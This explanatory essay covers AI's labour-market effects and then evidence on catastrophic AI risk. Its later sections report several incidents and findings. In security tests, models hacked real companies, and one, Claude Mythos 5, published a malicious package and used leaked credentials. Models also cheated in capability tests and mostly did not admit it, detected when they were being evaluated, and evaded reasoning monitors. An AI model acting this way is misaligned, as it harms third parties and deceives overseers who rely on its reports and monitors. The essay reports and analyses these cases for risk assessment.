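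That does not mean 75,000 jobs vanished each year. Fewer French employees were also leaving their jobs, so employers had fewer posts to refill, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. A young person who gets a temporary contract instead of a permanent one is worse off but not unemployed, and would also count as a loss here.

Statistics Canada found nearly the reverse. It used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and compared hiring just before ChatGPT's release with hiring in the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent in the jobs that AI could most easily take over, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency's economists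 saw "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. In January, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) had similarly found that employment generally grew regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI.

The weak point of that comparison is its age range, which groups teenagers working in shops with 25-year-old accountants. Canada's job market has been hardest on teenagers. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the economists, also mentioned American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration, which could easily hide a modest effect of AI on graduates. The Bank of Canada has found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have become slower to find work than others, while both groups still lose or leave jobs at about the same rate. This is closer to the American pattern, but the bank measured the change from 2019, so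 part of it may have happened before ChatGPT was released.

A Danish study provides some of the strongest evidence of no effect, because it identifies which workers used AI instead of inferring it from their occupations. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. However, their data end in 2024, before most companies had tried agents. The study also covers people already in work, who seem to be the safest group in the American data.

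The Budget Lab at Yale and the Brookings Institution looked at the whole American workforce. Money (2025) reported their conclusion that it was too soon to blame AI for slow hiring, because the underlying changes in the workforce began before most people used ChatGPT. A study on this scale would detect the collapse of a large occupation, but it could easily miss trouble among workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

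Surveys of employers are more positive, though less informative. Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used a European Central Bank survey of about 5,000 firms to study how AI affects hiring and firing, and Cyprus Mail reported the result under the headline *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe* (2026). Banque de France (2026) found that euro area manufacturers and service companies that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. This fits Jensen Huang's claim that more productive companies hire more people. But successful companies can afford both new software and new staff, so AI may not be the reason they are growing.

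### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

ChatGPT's effects are hard to isolate because the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. When borrowing becomes expensive, companies postpone expansion, and they usually stop hiring before they lay anyone off. This hurts new graduates most, because nearly all of them need to find a job.

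In Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, economists at Google use this timing to dispute the ADP study. Job advertisements in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. They argue that the later fall in employment was a delayed result of this drop, because employers did not replace workers who left in the ordinary way. Google sells AI and so has an interest in this explanation, but anyone can check the dates of the advertisements.

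Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the idea by adjusting for how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates. Young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind their employment in the least exposed fifth by 17.9 percentage points without the adjustment and 17.8 with it. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, such as construction, so it may not capture what higher rates did to software companies and consultancies in 2022.

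The later dates are harder for the Google economists to explain. The gap kept widening for years after rates peaked. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), from the lab where the ADP study's authors work, also reported that after adjusting for each firm's overall hiring, the decline was noticeable only from 2024. A hiring freeze in 2022 should have had its effect sooner, but an effect from AI could have come later because companies needed time to start using it. In the August revision, though, these adjusted estimates depended more heavily on how the researchers set up the calculation.

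The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020, when office staff, unlike waiters, could work from home. Among young workers, these occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones and have since lost about 30. The loss had cancelled the earlier gain by November 2022, and the other 17 points or so came afterwards. If companies were only correcting pandemic over-hiring, the decline should have stopped at the old level. Over-hiring may explain more of what happened to programmers. In Canada, according to Mehdi, hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding rose above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, compared with 1.9 percent in 2026.

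Differences in education are a more serious problem for the argument that AI is to blame. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap shrank from 18 points to 9. If graduates struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But language models are especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They therefore treat the two numbers as a range.

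Remote work may also explain some of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025, and found that this effect largely disappeared once they accounted for working from home, HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reported. One plausible reason is that juniors are harder to train when their colleagues are at home, so companies hire fewer of them. In the Stanford group's ADP payroll data, the same kind of adjustment reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles rather than payrolls.

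Working from home and exposure to AI are hard to separate because they often occur in the same jobs. People who can do their whole job on a laptop produce text, code or figures, which language models also produce. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes this connection for France and reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring for office jobs there.

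AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some exposed occupations. The decline continued after interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. But AI could account for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the American gap.

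### The whole economy in late 2026

American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, as HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). That is effectively zero in a country with about 160 million jobs, and the government may still revise the figure. Hiring had stalled even though the economy was growing at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

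Fast growth with few new jobs is roughly what Amodei described when he wrote that AI might make growth easy and fair distribution hard. However, one quarter is not enough to show that he was right, and part of the growth came from companies building data centres. This construction counts towards national output even if the AI never makes workers more productive.

Productivity grew at an ordinary pace. Output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. Bezos and Amodei both expect AI to raise productivity enormously, but this figure doesn't show such a rise. At 2.1 percent a year, output per hour takes 33 years to double. Even if all the gains went into pay, a couple on equal salaries would have to wait that long before one salary could support their current standard of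 living. Doubling productivity in ten years would require growth of about 7.2 percent a year.

Not all of the gains have gone into pay. Employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, in the third quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share had been drifting down for decades before ChatGPT, so AI may have had little to do with the latest fall. Still, the fall does not fit Bezos's forecast of a labour shortage, which would normally push the share up.

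AI may have had little effect on productivity because many companies still use it lightly or not at all. Only a quarter of American businesses use it, though more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies said AI had any effect on their operating profit, the same share as in its previous survey.

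French firms have adopted AI faster, but most have not yet seen a benefit. Genre and Parpais (2026) report a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees, conducted from February to April. Two-thirds of the firms used generative AI, and 31 percent of those users had already seen productivity gains. Over the next three years, the firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment, a less favorable outlook than that for the euro area as a whole.

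The managers surveyed did not expect their selling prices to fall significantly. Some worked for construction companies, and construction is one of the things Bezos predicts will get cheaper. Managers may misjudge how much competition will force them to cut prices, and Bezos was talking mainly about America. But his argument depends on companies passing on their savings, which these companies do not plan to do.

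### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to the same Fortune article. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The total is 2 percent of the 10.2 million people who would have to join the unemployed for Amodei's forecast to come true. A column in The Globe and Mail cites another study, which attributed fewer than 5 percent of a year's American layoffs to AI adoption.

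Goldman also estimates that construction connected with data centres has created 319,000 more jobs than the earlier trend would have. AI may so far have created more construction jobs than companies say it has eliminated in office work. But those jobs don't help a dismissed graphic designer much, and the builders will need other work once the data centres are finished.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Investors would rather hear that a business has become more efficient than that it hired too many people or is losing customers. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) says that employers sometimes blame AI for layoffs they make for other reasons. It finds that the first layoffs actually caused by AI are mainly in finance and information technology.

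Companies can also understate AI's role in layoffs, because admitting that they replaced people with software may anger remaining staff, customers and politicians. More importantly, a count of layoffs misses reduced hiring, such as when a bank recruits 50 graduates instead of 100. The ADP and French data both suggest that AI's effect comes mainly through hiring.

Amazon's case shows how hard it is to identify the cause of even one company's job cuts. The company has eliminated about 30,000 corporate jobs since late 2025, Murray-Sterzel reported. Bezos denies that AI was responsible, although chief executive Andy Jassy had predicted that AI would lead to cuts. After the first round, Jassy told analysts that the reason was the company's culture and, for the time being, not AI. The Globe and Mail's columnist writes that Amazon admitted it was reversing excessive hiring from the pandemic.

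These accounts can all be partly true, because managers cutting 30,000 jobs have different reasons for different teams. Where Amazon cut jobs and whether it refills them would be more informative than its explanations. If AI had taken over the work, the teams that used it most would have lost the most people and kept up their output, and Amazon would not refill the posts. If Amazon had hired too many people, the cuts would be deepest where it hired the most in 2020 and 2021. Outside economists can't check this because they don't have Amazon's records.

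### Radiologists and programmers

Two older forecasts have reached their deadlines. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten.

Bezos was right to dismiss such predictions about radiologists. Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than when Hinton spoke. Deena Mousa (2025) wrote in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year. A student who took Hinton's advice would have missed a secure and very well-paid career. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

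His mistake was to assume that if AI could do one task, it could replace the whole job. Radiologists spend much of their time on other things, such as advising colleagues and deciding which scans a patient needs, and hospitals want a doctor who is responsible for the diagnosis. Huang's distinction between the task and the purpose of a job fits radiology well. But radiology is also unusually protected because the law requires a licensed doctor, while a company doesn't need permission to replace a junior copywriter.

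Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, or by September 2025, and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Anthropic later stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). Anthropic may have passed 90 percent earlier, but Amodei did not limit his forecast to Anthropic, which has better access to Claude than any other company and more reason to use it. His forecast was too early for the software industry as a whole, and "essentially all" was too early even for Anthropic.

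His forecast was much closer than Hinton's, however. Many programmers thought it absurd when he made it, but it came true at one large company within about a year of his deadline. If his forecast about office jobs is late by a similar amount, it will still come true in the early 2030s.

It is less clear what happened to Anthropic's engineers. The company says they increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That doesn't necessarily mean 45 times as much useful software, since AI can easily produce more code than a task requires. Anthropic's experience shows that a company can hand nearly all of a task to AI and keep the people who used to do it, at least while it is growing as fast as Anthropic. An insurance company whose customers want no more policies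 than before may need fewer engineers if each can do far more.

### The Remote Labor Index

All these labour statistics describe what employers did with earlier AI models. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) suggests how quickly the statistics could become outdated. It tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The agents received the same instructions and files as the freelancers, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

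Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 percent in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21 percent. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

The amount of work lost to AI does not rise steadily with its success rate. Suppose a project takes a freelancer 12 hours, and a client needs 2 hours to check whether an AI has done it properly. The client tries the AI first and hires the freelancer only if it fails. The hours are invented, but the success rates come from the index.

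| AI's success rate | Checking | Freelancer's work, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 2 hours | 11.7 hours | 13.7 hours |
| 21 percent | 2 hours | 9.5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 41.3 percent | 2 hours | 7.0 hours | 9.0 hours |

Trying the AI first saves the client time only when its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the freelancer needs, a ratio of 17 percent here. With the best agent of October 2025, trying the AI first would have wasted almost two hours per project, so a sensible client would not have done so, and freelancers would have lost no work. At a success rate of 21 percent, the client saves half an hour, which may not be worth the trouble. At 41.3 percent, the client saves a quarter of the time, and the freelancer loses two projects in five. Below 17 percent, AI can improve a great deal without affecting employment, so statistics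 from such a period would look reassuring until shortly before the losses began.

The same calculation also offers some support for Bezos and Huang's view. Somebody still has to check the work, and if lower prices lead clients to order many more projects, freelancers could end up just as busy. Freelance projects also suit AI better than most jobs do, because the client has already defined the task and collected the files. Office workers often have to work out what the task is by talking to colleagues who disagree about it.

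The best models are also too new to have affected the employment studies. The ADP data end in June 2026 and the Canadian data in August, before Claude Fable 5.2 came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' laboratory now updates its main results every month, so the first payroll figures covering the period after the model's release should appear in early 2027.

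## What incidents, tests and forecasts show about catastrophic risk

Payroll companies and governments publish job figures every month, but the argument over catastrophic risk has no such regular source of evidence. A catastrophe would settle the argument too late to help anyone, and a year without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because even very worried people expect most years to pass safely. A smaller event can be more informative if worried people expect it and sceptics don't. Several possible examples came to light in 2026, when AI models from at least four companies broke into real organisations during security tests.

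### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 25 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and both think the danger is the same every year. The first person must then think the chance of getting through any given year safely is about 97.2 percent, because 0.972 to the tenth power is about 0.75. The second person must think it is 99.9 percent.

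An observer who starts by giving both views equal weight can update those weights with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The observer multiplies each view's weight by the probability its holder gave to what happened, then scales the results to add up to 100 percent. After one quiet year, the weight of the 25 percent view is 0.972 / (0.972 + 0.999), or 49.3 percent.

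| What the observer sees | Probability on the 25 percent view | Probability on the 1 percent view | New weight of the 25 percent view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quiet year | 97.2% | 99.9% | 49.3% |
| Five quiet years | 86.6% | 99.5% | 46.5% |
| Ten quiet years | 75% | 99% | 43.1% |
| A warning event happens | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| The warning event does not happen | 40% | 90% | 31% |

Even ten years without a catastrophe would leave the observer close to undecided. A single warning event, such as an AI system evading its developers for a month, could change the observer's view far more if the worried person had given it a 60 percent chance and the sceptic 10 percent. The absence of such an event would also be informative. But both people have to state their probabilities beforehand. Otherwise the sceptic can say afterwards that such events were bound to happen, and the worried person can treat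 any accident as proof.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, had 11 people who were worried about AI argue with 11 sceptics for eight weeks. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent.

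The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. The best was whether an evaluator would conclude that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups' views. The groups had similar expectations for the next few years but disagreed about the decades after that, so the 60 and 10 percent in the table are generous.

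### Break-ins during security tests

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The models got into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of its own tests. The company added a fourth case in September.

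Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security testing lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), until it confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May. The security firm Irregular was testing the models at the time. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, blames human error in setting up the test and writes that Gemini reportedly took no data. A Meta model had also hacked another company.

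Anthropic published the most detailed account of its own four cases on 9 September. All of them happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers hide a piece of secret data on a target machine and the model has to break in and find it. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment online.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. To buy a phone number it needed to register an email address, it tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email provider and opened an account with PyPI, the public repository that programmers install most Python software from. It published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Claude used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security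 company's database.

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the attack and altered the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, which saw the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and called its behaviour reckless.

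The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered the company because it shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unreleased research model decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet, then later realised its mistake and stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns.

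Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, no coordination between agents and no aim beyond the assigned task. The cases therefore fall short of the takeover that people fear. But the company was judging its own models, and METR has begun an independent investigation. A model can also be dangerous without hiding anything, and agents have used deception elsewhere. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, agents both exceeded their authority and used deception. The catalogue can't show how common such behaviour is, because it includes only known cases and omits the many tasks that went well.

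### Whether it is an engineering problem

Jensen Huang believes that better containment and monitoring would have prevented all of the break-ins, Nolan (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*. Huang compares AI agents to early websites, which could infect a computer with a virus until browsers began to run each site in isolation. He called the technology "completely in our control" and said that people who expect it to end civilisation should stop working on it.

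Some security specialists agree with him about the cause. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, describes OpenAI's breach as more about containment than about an attacker, and argues that the familiar rules of cybersecurity still decide the outcome. Others doubted the companies' motives. Constellation Research, in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, asks whether the disclosures were partly marketing and relays an analyst's joke that Anthropic was boasting of three break-ins to OpenAI's one.

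Anthropic agrees with much of Huang's diagnosis. It believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been offline, as intended, and it found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three cases it had studied in depth. However, it thinks Claude should behave well even when other protections fail, and its pre-release tests had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it would have classified the target as simulated based on that reasoning. Anthropic cites the difficulty of catching such behaviour as one reason to slow AI development.

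The browser comparison has limits. A website rarely needs anything from the rest of the computer, but an agent is useful because it can read files, send messages and log in to accounts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the UK government, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions. OpenAI's models had broken out of an environment meant to contain them. Containment also has to improve as fast as models get better at escaping it.

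Nvidia is selling a platform to contain AI agents, which it launched on 28 September. The platform has two parts: OpenShell, which restricts the files and networks an agent can reach, and Sentry, which monitors the agent from separate hardware and can stop it within milliseconds. An Nvidia vice president said that, from what the company knew, the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, points out that rapid AI development and greater spending on security would both increase Nvidia's chip sales. The platform may still work, and outsiders can test it by running a capable model inside it and instructing the model to escape.

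Huang sounded less confident on CNBC that day than he sometimes does. "We hope it's an engineering problem," he said of rogue AI, adding that he believed it was and that otherwise "it's not solvable" (Anadolu Agency's *Nvidia CEO hopes rogue AI is ‘engineering problem,’ otherwise ‘not solvable’*). In August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

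Dario Amodei also thinks that researchers can solve the problem, given time, but he and Huang differ over how many failures the world can withstand while engineers learn. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes, and no single crash was large enough to end aviation. Huang's approach should work if AI failures stay as small as those of 2026. But if a single failure could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as Amodei fears, engineers need to get more things right the first time. Sam Altman told *Vanity Fair* that the world might have to put up with "some bad things happening", including major hacks, in return for AI's benefits, whereas Huang wants no incidents at all.

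Neither side had published a probability for break-ins of this kind, so nobody can calculate exactly how much they should change an observer's view. If worried people would have given them a 90 percent chance and sceptics 60 percent, an observer who started evenly split between the two views would now give the worried view 60 percent. Anthropic's four cases should not count as four independent pieces of evidence, because the same outside partner built all the tests and the same kind of mistake put the models online.

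### Cheating, and knowing about the test

The break-ins were rare accidents, but testers can measure how often models cheat by running the same task hundreds of times. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. The institute counts as cheating any banned or out-of-scope action that a model takes as a shortcut to its goal, such as searching the internet for the solution. In 475 runs each, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1 percent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The models mostly did not admit to cheating. When a user challenged them, they called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time, CyberScoop reported.

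The security start-up Gray Swan found much larger differences between models when it launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company, cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. AISI used different tasks, so the results do not show that OpenAI's models improved from 14 percent to less than 1.

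Huang could cite these numbers as support. If one company can get cheating below 1 percent while another's model cheats in half of its runs, the problem seems to depend on how developers train their models. AISI's researchers also suspect the training methods. They found no link between a model's ability and how often it cheats, which is evidence against the fear that more capable models will inevitably behave worse. People who worry about AI can reply that the same rate of cheating does more harm when a model can do more, and that companies also release the models that cheat often. Even a model with a 0.8 percent rate would cheat 8,000 times in a million tasks if it cheated as often in them as in Gray Swan's scenarios.

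A low score could also mean that a model has detected the test. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), found more signs than before that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make GPT-6.2 Astra's score in Gray Swan's tests, the best of any model, less reassuring, though they don't prove that it behaved well because it detected the test.

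Test-awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 attack as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after they had correctly described their surroundings as simulated. Attacking a fake company hurts nobody, but Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as simulated while it was attacking real companies. A model that behaves badly whenever it identifies its surroundings as simulated is safe only if it can reliably identify real ones. Better tests would have to look exactly like real work, and they get harder to build as models get better at spotting the differences.

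### What experts estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the most widely quoted survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The 1,321 people asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of something as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

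Only 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that almost nobody dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction. Its best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines also gave a median of 5 percent. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it also suggests that many respondents were guessing.

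Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take the survey because he thought many of the questions assumed the "AI-doomer" perspective (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Wording can affect the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two similar questions about when machines could do human work produced median dates more than 69 years apart. Answers to the four questions about extinction varied less, with medians of 5 or 10 percent.

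The choice of respondents can matter even more. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, and the median answer before the event was about 50 percent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered. The models learned from what people write, so their answers are not an independent check on human opinion.

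For a more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 specific risks in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, which repeats its questions over several rounds so that participants can reconsider. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical safeguards, they expected five to remain above 10 percent, including cyberattacks and weapons as well as inequality and unemployment.

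"Catastrophic" had a broad meaning here, with examples such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A bad year for cybercrime or the job market could cause losses that large without killing anybody. The estimates also look high when combined. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of happening, there would be an 85 percent chance of at least one happening. The risks overlap, so the real total would be lower, but it is still hard to reconcile with what the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects.

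### The forecasting panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Jeff Bezos said that people who fear AI are "dead wrong" on the survey's second day. For one question, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 percent and the median superforecaster at 70 percent, while the public put it at 35 percent.

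If such an event happens, the experts see a 25 percent chance that it will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough probability of 15 percent by then. This is far below what the Delphi study implies, even though an event needs only 50 deaths to count here. The panel expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure to be the most likely causes.

The panel also considered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts made one forecast for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

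| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are medians for the experts. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a huge one. The survey closed before OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed their break-ins, so surveying the same people again would show whether those events changed their minds.

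The panel's forecasts deserve some trust, but not a great deal. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term forecasts from 169 participants in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. In the same tournament, AI experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100 at 12 percent and superforecasters at about 2 percent, and the similar accuracy gives little reason to prefer either group's estimate. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts had given AI an 8.6 percent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters had given it 2.3 percent. An AI achieved that score in July 2025.

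### What the executives' numbers are worth

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the probability of "doom". Amodei's is 10 to 25 percent, Musk's 10 to 30 and Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20, while Yann LeCun's is below 0.01 percent. The numbers are not comparable, because some people mean extinction and others a permanent loss of human power, and they have different periods in mind. In September 2025 Amodei spoke of a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could describe outcomes ranging from dictatorship to extinction.

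Huang told a technology conference in September 2026 that many such figures were made up, the Chinese news site DoNews reported. He is right that nobody has a method for calculating them. But as evidence he listed failed predictions about radiologists, programmers and entry-level jobs, which have no bearing on whether people can control AI. He also said that half of entry-level jobs had been predicted to disappear within six to nine months, but Amodei's forecast was for one to five years.

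Huang soon told CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, the year by which an Anthropic whistleblower had warned that AI could "kill us all" (Martindale, 2026, *AI leaders clash over safety fears*). Taken literally, Huang's figure means that no evidence could ever change his mind, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero always stays zero. If he meant "very unlikely", it is close to the expert panel's 0.08 percent for slow progress. With rapid progress, however, the same experts see a 1 percent chance of more than 800 million deaths by 2030. Huang would find it hard to argue that progress is slow, because he said at the September conference that AI had already reached human-level intelligence.

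Amodei's 10 to 25 percent also looks less extreme beside the panel's estimate of 10 percent by 2100 if progress is rapid, though he gave no date and may have meant something broader than mass death. He and Huang appear so far apart partly because Huang was talking about the next four years and Amodei about an indefinite future.

Executives know things that survey respondents don't, such as how unreleased models behave, but a number is a poor way to share that knowledge. Test records are better, as Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 shows. Forecasts of specific events would also help. Amodei's warning about a botnet gives a date but no probability of an actual attack. If he and Huang both published a probability, observers could work out how much the outcome should change their views.
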